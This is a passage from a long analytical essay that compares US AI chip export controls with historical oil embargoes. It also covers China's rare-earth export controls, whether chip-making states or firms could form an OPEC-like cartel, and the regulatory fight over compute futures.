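| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 80 | 29% | 120 | 38% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 64 | 14% | 136 | 25% | None |

After two years, the oil importer's tankers and aircraft stop. The side without new chips still has 64 units, enough to train and run useful models, but it is far behind its rival, which has 400. In the leaky case, the restricted side's total grows every year even as its share falls by half, so reports that Chinese companies are building ever larger data centres do not prove that the controls have failed.

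Better software makes the effect even harder to see. If both sides learn to do twice as much with each chip every year, the 64 remaining units will do the work of 256 original ones. The side under embargo will have much better AI than when the embargo began but will still be just as far behind in computing power.

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people could look at the same events and disagree about whether the controls were working. An embargo on chips would probably matter most if the side with 400 units could use its extra compute to do something decisive, because the other side's small share would then be a serious disadvantage. If 64 units are enough for every important use, having 400 gives little advantage.

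### China's own chips and its share of compute

China can already make AI chips, but estimates of how many vary. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. If Bloomberg's report is right, Huawei's 2025 output was about 300,000 and Kessler's estimate was too low.

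These totals also overstate what Chinese factories did by themselves. CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the processor pieces used in Huawei's chips, for customers that concealed Huawei's involvement. Each 910C needs two, so they could supply about a million chips. The January 2025 foundry rule was a response to this problem. High-bandwidth memory has been another constraint since the United States restricted it in December 2024.

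Counting chips is misleading because Nvidia's are faster than Huawei's. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He supports the controls, and a forecast for 2027 could easily be wrong. But as in the example above, Huawei can increase production every year and still fall further behind if Nvidia increases it faster. The 140,000 chips in the 2024 smuggling estimate may have given China as much computing power as Huawei produced, or more.

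The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in known AI clusters worldwide and China about 15 percent. Its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose restricted chips. The estimate also counts clusters by location, so a data centre in Malaysia that serves Chinese customers counts as Malaysian. China therefore probably had access to more than 15 percent of compute before the November rule.

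### How the forecasts fared

| Forecast | Outcome verdict | Mechanism verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The controls would finish off China's chip industry (lidangzzz, October 2022) | Did not happen | Failed because existing plants kept working and foreign supplies kept arriving |
| China would develop its own advanced chipmaking machines (Wennink, January 2023) | Not yet due | Looks sound so far |
| China would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones (Huang, May 2023) | Partly happened | Partly right, but Beijing wanted its own chips anyway |
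| Cutting off chips could trigger a war (Allison, June 2020) | Too vague to judge; no war by December 2026 | Two conditions that mattered in 1941 were missing |

**Crippling China.** The forecast of collapse failed within a year. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor of a generation that the controls were supposed to keep out of China's reach. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the processor with an older type of ASML machine that China could still buy. The thread's author had assumed that a chip plant stops when its American suppliers leave, as an engine stops without fuel. But although a plant needs spare parts and maintenance, the equipment it already has can keep running for a long time while its owner looks for other suppliers.

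A weaker forecast, that the controls would slow Chinese AI developers without crippling them, has done better. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, so his statement is good evidence that the controls were holding Chinese companies back. Technopolis News reported in November 2026 that every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. If that is right, Chinese developers still needed the chips badly enough to go to considerable trouble to get them, and the controls had raised their costs without stopping them. According to EconoTimes, American senators cited estimates in November 2026 that China's best AI was six to nine months behind, which is a delay but not a crippling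 one.

**Self-sufficiency.** Huang was right that China would build more of its own chips. By August 2026, according to James, homemade chips had cornered the Chinese market. But China is not yet self-sufficient, as the smuggling and the rented data centres show. It is also unclear how much the controls contributed to the shift. Beijing had set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and published ambitious targets for home production in 2015, long before the United States restricted AI chips. The effect of the controls should therefore be judged against a China that was already trying to replace foreign chips, but whose technology companies preferred to buy Nvidia's. By removing that option, the controls gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win.

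The H200 provided a rough test of the policy Huang drew from his forecast. If American refusals to sell chips had caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, approving sales should have weakened it. Instead, Beijing turned away most of the deliveries, and the sales in 2026 did not restore China's old dependence on American chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Huang's defenders can reply that the offer came too late, after three years of controls had convinced Beijing that American supplies were unreliable, and the November rule will not have changed that view.

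The backfire argument also predicted that American companies would suffer, and that prediction has been less accurate. An oil exporter that boycotts a large customer can usually expect to lose revenue, but Nvidia lost most of its Chinese sales and still could not keep up with demand elsewhere.

Wennink's forecast is about machines, which take much longer to copy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine that only ASML sells. The prototype could produce extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips, which the government was aiming for in 2028. Importers took about a decade to weaken OPEC after 1973, so it is too early to count the lack of a finished machine against his forecast.

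China has not responded to the chip controls by going to war. It has held large military exercises around Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, but its claim to the island is much older than the chip industry. Its direct responses have been economic, including restricting mineral exports, investigating American companies and pressing Chinese firms to avoid Nvidia.

Allison's question was reasonable, and four peaceful years do not show that the risk was zero. But two things that pushed Japan towards war in 1941 were missing in China's case. China's computers were not going to stop working by a certain date, so waiting was much less dangerous for its leaders than for Japan's. China also could not solve the problem by conquest. Japan captured oil fields and resumed pumping, but an army that captured TSMC's plants would need a steady supply of foreign parts, materials and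 software, and TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the plants inoperable. Japan was also negotiating to get American oil back in the autumn of 1941, whereas in 2026 China refused most of the American chips it could have had.

### The case for loosening, and what has happened since

In February 2026, the Brookings Institution published a case for looser controls that assumed AI progress had levelled off. If so, a country with a quarter of the compute will match the best models a little later, and refusing to sell it chips gives up revenue for a short delay. But if models are still improving quickly, the country with more compute will keep reaching new abilities first, and some of those may be dangerous in the months before anyone else has them.

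By December 2026, the premise no longer held. On 2 December, the day before Huang testified, the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put existing systems at risk. Introducing McGuire's comments, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the warning showed how much was at stake in Huang's answers about smuggling. A rival's supply of chips matters more as leading models become more capable.

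Other arguments for selling more chips do not depend on a plateau. Huang argues that the United States benefits when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. This is more persuasive for Indonesia or Brazil, which now need licences too, than for China, which has made clear that it wants to stop relying on that technology. Rapid progress also creates a problem for supporters of the controls, because it makes every restricted chip more valuable to a Chinese developer and so increases what a smuggler can earn.

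Congress is moving towards tighter rules, and McGuire expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the older type that SMIC used for Huawei's phone. Banning these machines would slow Chinese chip production far more than limiting sales of finished chips, but it would also give Chinese engineers an even stronger reason to develop their own machines, as Wennink predicted they would.

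## Rare earths as China's oil

China supplies rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and the United States buys them, the reverse of the two countries' roles in the chip embargo. People who compare rare earths with oil usually quote a remark attributed to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader: "The Middle East has oil, China has rare earths."

Most accounts date Deng's remark to 1992, but accounts differ on where he made it. Caixin's *Charts of the Day* (2019) places it in the eastern province of Jiangsu, and Asia Times places it at a mine in Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. China Economic Review's *Rare error* acknowledges that it may be apocryphal. Julie Klinger, a geographer at the University of Delaware, accepts the quotation but disputes its usual meaning. Klinger found that Chinese sources from the early 1990s, just after Iraq lost the Gulf War, treated Middle Eastern oil mainly as something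 that had drawn in Western armies. Deng may therefore have been warning that China's minerals could attract the same attention.

According to Domino Theory's *How a Deng Xiaoping Quote Became China Watchers' Favorite Anecdote*, Deng's remark first appeared in an August 2009 New York Times article that compared China's new export limits with OPEC's use of oil. From 2009 on, journalists and analysts took the remark to mean that China could use rare earths as Arab producers had used oil in 1973. That forecast is theirs, since Deng himself predicted nothing that can be tested.

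### Why refining matters more than ore

An AI chip contains very small amounts of rare earths, but chip plants and data centres depend on them. They also depend on gallium and germanium, which are not rare earths.

| Material | Typical use |
|---|---|
| Neodymium, dysprosium, terbium | Strong magnets for hard drives, fans and the motors that position silicon wafers |
| Yttrium | Oxide coatings that protect the inside of etching machines |
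| Cerium | Powder for polishing wafers and glass |
| Gallium | Power-supply chips, and lasers that send data between machines |
| Germanium | Optical fibre and some communications chips |

A rare-earth magnet keeps working for years once it is inside a machine. The factories that build data-centre equipment therefore need a continuous supply of rare earths, but the owner of a data centre does not. Wang, Cook and Teixeira make a similar point about solar panels and electric cars in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*.

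Rare earth ore is fairly common. Cerium is more abundant in the Earth's crust than copper, according to Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, and China Economic Review noted that China had 95 percent of world production but only 37 percent of reserves. Separating the elements is harder, because they are so alike chemically that a refinery has to repeat the same extraction step hundreds of times, often leaving radioactive waste. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026) puts China's share at 70 percent of mining, 90 percent of separation and processing, and 93 percent of magnet manufacturing. Gallium and germanium are mostly by-products of refining aluminium and zinc, so a country without those industries cannot start producing them just by opening a mine.

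China's position in rare earths is closer to Japan's in memory chips than to Saudi Arabia's in oil. Other countries can build rare earth refineries, but they need time, skilled engineers and prices high enough to cover the refineries' costs.

### The halt of 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Japan detained the captain. On 21 September Japanese companies began to report that rare earths from China had stopped arriving. Japan released the captain on the 25th, but delays continued into November.

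China never announced an embargo, and some scholars doubt that it imposed one. Beijing had already cut its export quotas sharply in July, partly to limit pollution and partly to keep more manufacturing at home, and Japan's monthly trade figures show no clear break. Wang and colleagues reply that those figures combine cheap elements with the scarce ones that matter most. They also cite a Japanese government survey in which all 31 firms that traded in rare earths reported new obstacles after 21 September. Even exporters with unused quota held back. Wang and colleagues think Beijing seized an opportunity rather than followed a long-standing plan, and this explanation fits the evidence better than a grand strategy or a coincidence does. The halt may have helped to free the captain, but China was also applying other pressure, such as detaining four Japanese citizens.

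Prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, according to Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. Cerium went from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 at its peak, Human Progress reports. Buyers and investors responded quickly:

- The trading house Sojitz and Japan's state minerals agency put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company that was building a refinery in Malaysia.
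- The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California.
- Some makers of high-end glass replaced cerium with other polishing materials, as Seaman (2012) describes. Japan had bought 82 percent of its rare earths directly from China in 2010, and that share fell.
- Some Chinese exporters evaded the restrictions by shipping rare earths in mixtures that the rules did not cover.

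The United States also took China to the World Trade Organization in March 2012. China lost, and relaxed its restrictions in 2015.

By then many people had concluded that the weapon was weak. A Council on Foreign Relations study by the political scientist Eugene Gholz found that China had far less leverage than many believed (Levi (2014), in *Does China Have a Rare Earth Weapon?*, introduces the study). Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust* called the weapon "a dud". *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* later treated 2010 as a best case for effective sanctions, and argued that even then market adjustments kept the cost to Japan low.

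Alfaro and colleagues found that the restrictions helped China's competitors. Companies outside China took out many more patents on using rare earths efficiently or replacing them. In industries there whose sensitivity to rare earths was one standard deviation above average, exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster in 2010–18 than in 2002–09. Industries in China that used a lot of rare earths had no similar gain.

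This was good evidence about a price shock but not about a shortage, because buyers in 2010 and 2011 could still get most of what they needed if they paid enough. A shortage of magnets, like a shortage of the gallium in a chip, does far more harm than a high price, since a carmaker can survive a tenfold price rise but cannot finish a car without magnets.

The new supply also proved fragile. Prices fell, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. The next owner of its Mountain Pass mine spent years sending concentrated ore to China for refining. Lynas survived with Japanese help, but did not produce separated dysprosium commercially until 2025. Japan's dependence on China has climbed back to around 70 percent, according to *Lessons from Japan’s efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*. In April 2010 GAO estimated that rebuilding an American supply chain might take up to 15 years. That estimate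 turned out to be about right, or even optimistic, though Gizmodo had quoted it in 2014 as an example of the panic.

### The controls of 2023 to 2025

China's next restrictions were open and had a basis in law. They also became harder to avoid.

| Start | Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
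| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, refining technology and some foreign-made goods | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

China imposed its December 2024 export ban a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The ban applied only to the United States, so supplies could still be rerouted through other countries, as they could during the 1973 Arab oil embargo. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, which published Wang and colleagues' article, predicted that American firms could buy through third countries just as Huawei did. Reuters later found unusually large American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico.

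China's export rules of April 2025, a response to President Trump's tariffs, applied to every destination. They resembled the Arab producers' cut in total output, which did the real damage in 1973. Some manufacturers had about a week's supply of magnets. Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan, Indian carmakers cut production, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week.

On 9 October 2025 China went much further, announcing that foreign companies would need Beijing's approval to export magnets if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, or if the magnets were made with Chinese technology. China would in principle refuse applications for foreign military users and for companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, according to CSET's *MOFCOM Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). Officials would review applications case by case if the end use was logic chips of 14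 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or AI with potential military uses, according to Mayer Brown (2025). These categories are almost identical to the ones in American chip controls (Geopolitechs, *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths*). Evenett cites an assessment that the rule could have required Chinese approval even for an American-made processor going to an American laboratory.

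Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff, and three weeks later he and Xi agreed a truce near Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year and promised general licences, which let an approved customer buy a set volume over a year. The United States put off extending its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

### Supplies since the truce

Evenett compared Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same six months in the four previous years. China shipped 33.2 million kilograms of magnets, about a quarter more than average. Japan received 50 percent more than usual and the European Union 36 percent more, but the United States received 9 percent less. Shipments of mixed and alloyed rare earths to the United States were down 60 percent, and China sent it no yttrium metal.

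Evenett sees signs of "divide and rule" in these figures and suggests that the United States may be suffering for starting the trade war. The evidence for deliberate punishment is suggestive but thin. Trade in the metals is very irregular, and of the five that China did not ship to the United States, four had also gone unshipped in an earlier year. The data also exclude oxides, the form of yttrium used in chip-tool coatings, so they provide little information about supplies to chipmakers.

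On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause in the October rules by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it did the same for its paused ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. The April licences were never paused and still cover dysprosium and terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stressed that the ban on sales to American military users also remains.

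### Strong for years, weaker over decades

Alfaro and colleagues' model helps to explain why people could reasonably call the weapon a dud in 2014 and still give way to it in 2025. The model combines rare earths with labour, and the estimates show that in most industries one is a poor substitute for the other. In the extreme case, where substitution is impossible, output *Y* depends on whichever input runs short:

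*Y* = min(*aR*, *bL*)

*R* is the quantity of rare earths, *L* is labour, and *a* and *b* measure how much output a factory gets from a unit of each. If *R* is the limiting input and falls by half, output falls by half even if the factory hires more people. But if engineers learn to make the same product with half as much dysprosium, *a* doubles and output recovers.

When *a* is fixed, the full model shows large gains for China and considerable losses elsewhere. These losses almost disappear once companies can innovate. The model has no timescale, so it cannot show how long *a* stays fixed. The cases above suggest that a factory runs out of magnets in about a week, and that new refining takes from several years to 15 years to replace China's.

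| Forecast | Outcome verdict | Mechanism verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China could use rare earths as OPEC used oil (commentators from 2009) | Partly happened in 2010, happened in 2025 | Partly right: the power came from refining, and worked through stoppages more than price |
| Markets would blunt the weapon (Gholz, 2014) | Partly happened | Sound for prices and the more common elements, but new refining did not keep up |
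| Markets could quickly undermine China's leverage again (Human Progress, 2025) | Did not happen | Failed because stocks ran out long before new plants could open |

The first verdict is generous because the commentators set no date and did not define success. The test used here, whether China could withhold supplies and get something in return from a stronger country, was chosen in hindsight. Gholz's claim was about China's leverage in 2014, and he may well have been right about that.

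New producers can still weaken China's hold on rare earths if governments support them when prices fall. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, the owner of Mountain Pass, a minimum price for ten years, a protection Molycorp lacked. Some American officials hoped to reduce dependence on China significantly within a year, but as of December 2026 China still refined more than 90 percent of the world's supply.

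### What China's leverage did to the chip controls

In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo argues that mineral licensing has turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. Events in 2025 support this. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the return of Nvidia's H20 to the deal on magnets, and the blacklist extension was part of the bargain at Busan. But China's leverage had limits, and Washington kept its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

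Triolo also predicts that China's licensing will constrain American action for at least a decade. It is too early to judge that forecast, but its first serious test went against it. Washington issued its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres days before Trump met Xi, when the truce was about to expire. 信報財經新聞's *中國延長對美出口關鍵礦產禁令暫停期* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understanding, but Beijing still extended its suspension of the ban on critical mineral exports to the United States. Beijing may be saving its threatened countermeasures for the January deadlines. It may also have learned from 2010 that each cut-off gives customers another reason to pay for refineries elsewhere, as the United States and its partners are now trying to do under initiatives such as Pax Silica.

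Forecasters who compared the chip controls to an oil embargo mostly asked whether China would collapse, find substitutes or fight, and gave less attention to whether it would cut off exports in return. The 1941 embargo on Japan made this easy to miss, because Japan's most important export to the United States was raw silk, which American companies were already replacing with nylon. China could retaliate much more effectively. Forecasters had an early warning of this by the summer of 2023, when China began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, less than ten months after the first chip controls.

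## An OPEC of computing power

China can restrict rare earths by itself because it refines more than 90 percent of them. No oil producer has a share like that, so five of them founded OPEC in 1960 to act together. Skornia was already looking for an "OPEC of semiconductors" in 1984, and the idea has returned with AI. It now covers three different forecasts:

- The allied states that make advanced chips will limit supplies together.
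- A few companies will control the supply and price of compute.
- Buyers and sellers will trade compute on exchanges, as they trade crude oil.

If computing power comes to be traded on exchanges, the other two forecasts are somewhat less likely, because a commodity market works best when many sellers offer an interchangeable good.

In 2025, a commentator on illuminem, a sustainability website, warned that an "AI cartel (digital OPEC)" could disrupt whole countries, as the Arab oil embargo did in 1973. Governments would have to ration compute and put defence ahead of uses such as TikTok. The commentator gave no date for this and did not name the cartel's members or make clear whether they would be states or companies.

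In *Digital oil* (International Affairs, 2025), Russell and McGravey argued that oil is a better guide than nuclear weapons to the strategic problems of AI. They recommended international bodies to oversee access to the raw materials for chips. This is a proposal rather than a forecast, and its aim is nearly the opposite of a cartel's.

The forecast about trading is clearer. On 5 May 2026 Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, told a conference that "a new asset class will be buying futures of compute" (Preston, 2026). A futures contract fixes a price now for something due later. Fink based his forecast on a shortage of computing power, not on a comparison with oil. In Geo News' *Compute is the new oil*, the chairman of Pakistan's virtual-assets regulator added that comparison, saying that the oil shock of 1973 led to crude futures in 1983 and that the 2023 shortage of Nvidia's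 H100 chips would lead to compute futures.

### How OPEC has behaved

All of these forecasters took it for granted that OPEC works. The political scientist Jeff Colgan tested that assumption for the years since 1982, when OPEC began assigning production quotas. Colgan (2014), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, looked for four signs of a cartel and found none of them:

- **Joining should slow a country's output.** Production grew at almost the same rate in the five years after a country joined as in the five years before.
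- **Members should keep to their quotas.** From 1982 to 2009, OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96 percent of the time. The nine main members produced 10 percent more than they had agreed, on average.
- **Output should follow the quotas.** Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8 percent of the monthly variation in those nine members' production.
- **Members should extract oil more slowly than other producers.** They did not do so to a significant degree, once Colgan accounted for differences such as oil wealth, investment risk and war.

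The comparison with non-members matters most, because OPEC could expect members to exceed their quotas and set the quotas low to compensate. Even if OPEC caused the whole remaining gap, members other than Saudi Arabia would have withheld only about 2 percent of the world's oil in 2009. Colgan found weak evidence that Saudi Arabia holds back oil on its own.

Colgan thinks countries stay in OPEC for the prestige. Membership was associated with diplomatic representation from about nine more countries, roughly the same increase as having nuclear weapons. Colgan also thinks the 1973 embargo contributed less to that year's oil shock than most accounts suggest, estimating that it removed only 2 to 4 percent of world output for a few months at most. More of the price rise came from oil-producing governments raising the posted price, which determined the taxes oil companies paid.

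Not everyone accepts this. Another economist whom Colgan cites described OPEC as "much more than a noncooperative oligopoly, but less than a frictionless cartel". The study also ends before 2016, when Russia and others joined OPEC's members in a larger group, OPEC+. In April 2020 that group agreed to cut about a tenth of the world's supply and largely did so. But the pandemic had already eliminated much of the demand, so members would have struggled to sell that oil anyway.

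The United Arab Emirates left OPEC+ in May 2026, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026). At a meeting on 29 November, the remaining members could not agree on how much oil each was able to produce, which they needed to know to set quotas. Consultants had put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq, which wants a higher quota, said the figure was too low and has threatened to leave. The group published no quotas for 2027.

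### Whether chip-making states could form a cartel

A cartel needs few sellers, a shared interest in selling less, buyers who cannot go elsewhere, an agreement on how much each member will produce, and a way to catch members who cheat. Three American initiatives have come closest to being a cartel of chip-making states.

| | Few sellers? | Shared interest in selling less? | Buyers without alternatives? | A way to catch cheats? |
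|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OPEC** | Partly: 41% of world output in 2009 | Partly: some members want to pump more | In the short run | Weak |
| **Chip 4** | Yes, for advanced chips | No | Mostly, for advanced chips | None |
| **AI Diffusion Rule** | Yes | No: the United States acted alone | Mostly, for the best chips | Licences and reports, never put to use |
| **Pax Silica** | At some stages of production | No: many members mainly buy chips | At some stages | None announced |

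In March 2022 the United States proposed the "Chip 4" talks with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The four had nearly all of the world's capacity to design and make advanced chips, so they met the condition of few sellers better than OPEC ever has. But South Korea hesitated for months because China and Hong Kong bought about 60 percent of its chip exports. Senior officials held a video meeting in February 2023 to discuss how to keep supply chains working, according to Taiwan's foreign ministry, but they announced no output limits or prices.

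**The AI Diffusion Rule.** This rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, did contain quotas. It sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while about two dozen countries, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Most other countries faced a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027. At about 15,800 units for each H100, that is

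790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 chips

A country could double its cap by aligning its technology policies with those of the United States. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and trusted companies could apply for separate allowances. An American cloud company with the highest level of trust still had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one capped country.

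Like OPEC quotas, these caps limited quantities, but they applied to buyers rather than producers. OPEC's members accept quotas hoping to earn more per barrel, whereas Nvidia expected to lose sales and called the rule "misguided". Washington also set the tiers without giving its allies a vote, and 17 of the European Union's 27 members ended up with caps. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, so nobody learned whether the capped countries would have accepted it or turned to Chinese suppliers.

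The declaration behind Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, openly compares computing power to oil. According to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, the declaration's prologue states that the twentieth century ran on oil and steel, and that the twenty-first "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". The declaration had ten signatories by early 2026, including two Gulf states. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC respectively, attended the launch in December 2025 but did not sign there.

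Pax Silica's members want secure supplies and less dependence on China. Some of them make chips or chipmaking materials, but others mainly buy them and would lose from higher prices. A closer precedent than OPEC is the International Energy Agency, which oil importers founded in 1974 to protect themselves from another embargo. However, its members must hold emergency oil reserves, and Pax Silica has no equivalent.

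### Why the allies would gain little from fixing prices

OPEC's members all sell crude oil, so each benefits when another pumps less. The main chip-making states mostly supply different things: Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese manufacturing, South Korean memory, and American designs. Some of their companies compete, as Samsung and TSMC do, but a buyer of AI chips needs all four. CSIS notes that compute has several chokepoints, whereas oil can be captured in one place.

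When sellers supply different parts of the same product, an agreement on prices can make the product cheaper and increase sales, the opposite of OPEC's effect. Suppose two monopolists each supply one essential part of a machine at no cost to themselves, and the number of machines sold equals 12 minus the combined price of the parts. If they set prices separately, each does best by charging 4, so the combined price is 8, they sell 4 machines, and they earn 32 between them. If they set prices together, they do best with a combined price of 6, which sells 6 machines and earns them 36. The combined price is higher when they act separately because each monopolist ignores the sales that the other loses when it raises its own price.

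Chipmaking is more complicated than this, but the example shows why there is so little reason to expect the home governments of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia to agree on higher prices. Cutting off a customer is much easier, because a state with a monopoly on one essential part can stop the whole machine without quotas or help from the suppliers of the other parts.

### What market share does to power over price

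Single companies have more power over price than any of these groups of states. Economists measure a seller's power by how many sales it loses when it raises its price. If the price rises by 1 percent, buyers cut their total purchases by *e* percent, and rival sellers increase their output by *f* percent. The seller loses out both ways. With a market share of *s*, the percentage of its own sales that it loses is

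(*e* + (1 − *s*)*f*) / *s*

This is the demand elasticity that the seller faces. Suppose *e* and *f* are both 0.3, meaning that neither buyers nor rivals can adjust much in the short run. A group with 40 percent of the market, about OPEC's share, then faces an elasticity of

(0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.4 = 1.2

The result is 0.37 for a company with a 90 percent share, which is roughly TSMC's share of the most advanced chip manufacturing. The table also includes Saudi Arabia, which produced 12 percent of the world's oil in 2009, and an oil producer with a 3 percent share.

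| Seller | Market share | Elasticity it faces | Approximate rise in price if it cuts output by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small oil producer | 3% | 19.7 | 0.5% |
| Saudi Arabia alone | 12% | 4.7 | 2% |
| OPEC acting as one | 40% | 1.2 | 8% |
| Dominant chip supplier | 90% | 0.37 | 27% |

If OPEC cuts output by 10 percent and the price rises by 8 percent, its revenue falls slightly. It may still gain, since it saves the cost of pumping and can sell the oil later. But the small producer gives up a tenth of its sales and gets almost nothing in return, so it has a strong reason to cheat and let others make the cuts, which fits what Colgan found. The dominant chip supplier has no partners to monitor, and its revenue rises by about 14 percent.

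An elasticity below 1 cannot last if a company is trying to maximize profit, because it would keep raising its price until customers bought much less or found another supplier. Both responses get stronger over several years. With *e* at 1 and *f* at 3, the company with 90 percent would face an elasticity of about 1.4, and OPEC one of 7. OPEC faced roughly this kind of change after 1973, as its customers conserved oil and drilled elsewhere.

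### Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as single sellers

Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each dominate one stage of AI chip production, but they have no agreement to restrict output. A contributor to Geo News wrote that TSMC's position makes OPEC "look diversified". That was already true when he wrote it, so it does not count as a forecast.

These companies don't all use their power in the same way. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia kept about 75 percent of its revenue after the direct costs of what it sold. TSMC kept about 56 percent in 2024 and ASML about 51 percent, although no other company sells an equivalent of ASML's most advanced machines. Their costs differ too much for these margins to measure market power precisely, but the company with the largest market share does not always have the largest margin. ASML has a handful of big customers, who can bargain hard and whose orders it will need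 again for the next generation of machines.

Even Nvidia did not charge all it could during the 2023 shortage. A Geo News contributor reported that resellers were getting a third more than the list price for an H100 and that new orders took 8 to 11 months. Nvidia could have raised its price until the queue disappeared, but by leaving the queue in place, it could decide who got chips first. For a government or a new cloud company, a place near the front could matter more than the price.

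Nvidia has also kept pressing its suppliers to make more chips, the opposite of what OPEC is supposed to do. Its rivals constrain it less than one would expect from their number, because AMD and Google also depend on TSMC. They cannot quickly increase output when Nvidia's prices rise, so *f* in the formula is low for now.

The closest thing to an OPEC of semiconductors was a conspiracy among memory makers. Between about 1999 and 2002, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida fixed the prices of the DRAM they sold to computer manufacturers. They pleaded guilty in the United States and paid more than $700 million in fines. Micron also took part but avoided a fine by cooperating with prosecutors. Skornia had expected a Japanese cartel, but only one of the five companies, Elpida, was Japanese.

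The memory market suited price-fixing because a few companies made nearly identical products. Three companies now make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, so a cartel of companies is more plausible there than in processors or lithography. However, antitrust law gives each member a reason to confess before the others do. OPEC's member governments do not face that danger, because American courts have refused to hear antitrust claims against them.

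### Whether compute trades like crude oil

No US exchange had won approval to list compute futures by mid-November 2026. The exchange operator CME had planned to launch two contracts on 5 October, one for Nvidia's H100 chip and one for its newer B200. Each would cover a month's rental of one chip, according to 金融界's *芝商所(CME.US)计划于10月5日推出算力期货 开辟对冲AI风险新途径* (2026). Pete Keavey, who runs CME's energy business, compared this to oil's progress from simple buying and selling to a global futures market.

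In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, asked for public comments and barred exchanges from listing compute contracts in the meantime (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*). The prediction market Kalshi, which already offered a similar product, withdrew it. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had complained that his own contract faced a long review while Kalshi's was available. The CFTC received more than 100 responses, and exchanges were still seeking approval on 18 November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

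The regulator's main doubt concerned fungibility. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC suggested that compute may not yet be uniform or widely traded enough to support a futures market. Several things stop one hour of chip time from standing in for another:

- A B200 does far more work in an hour than an H100 and has more than twice the memory.
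- A developer training a large model needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The same number of hours on scattered machines is of little use.
- Location affects electricity costs, the speed of the connection to users and which country's laws apply. Since November, it can also determine whether a Chinese company may rent the chips at all.
- A customer who reserves chips for three years is buying something different from one whose provider can take them back at any moment.

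CME's plan reflects the first of these differences. In May, one standard hour seemed set to represent several kinds of chip, but by August each chip had its own contract. Rival exchanges are also using different price benchmarks, according to *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026).

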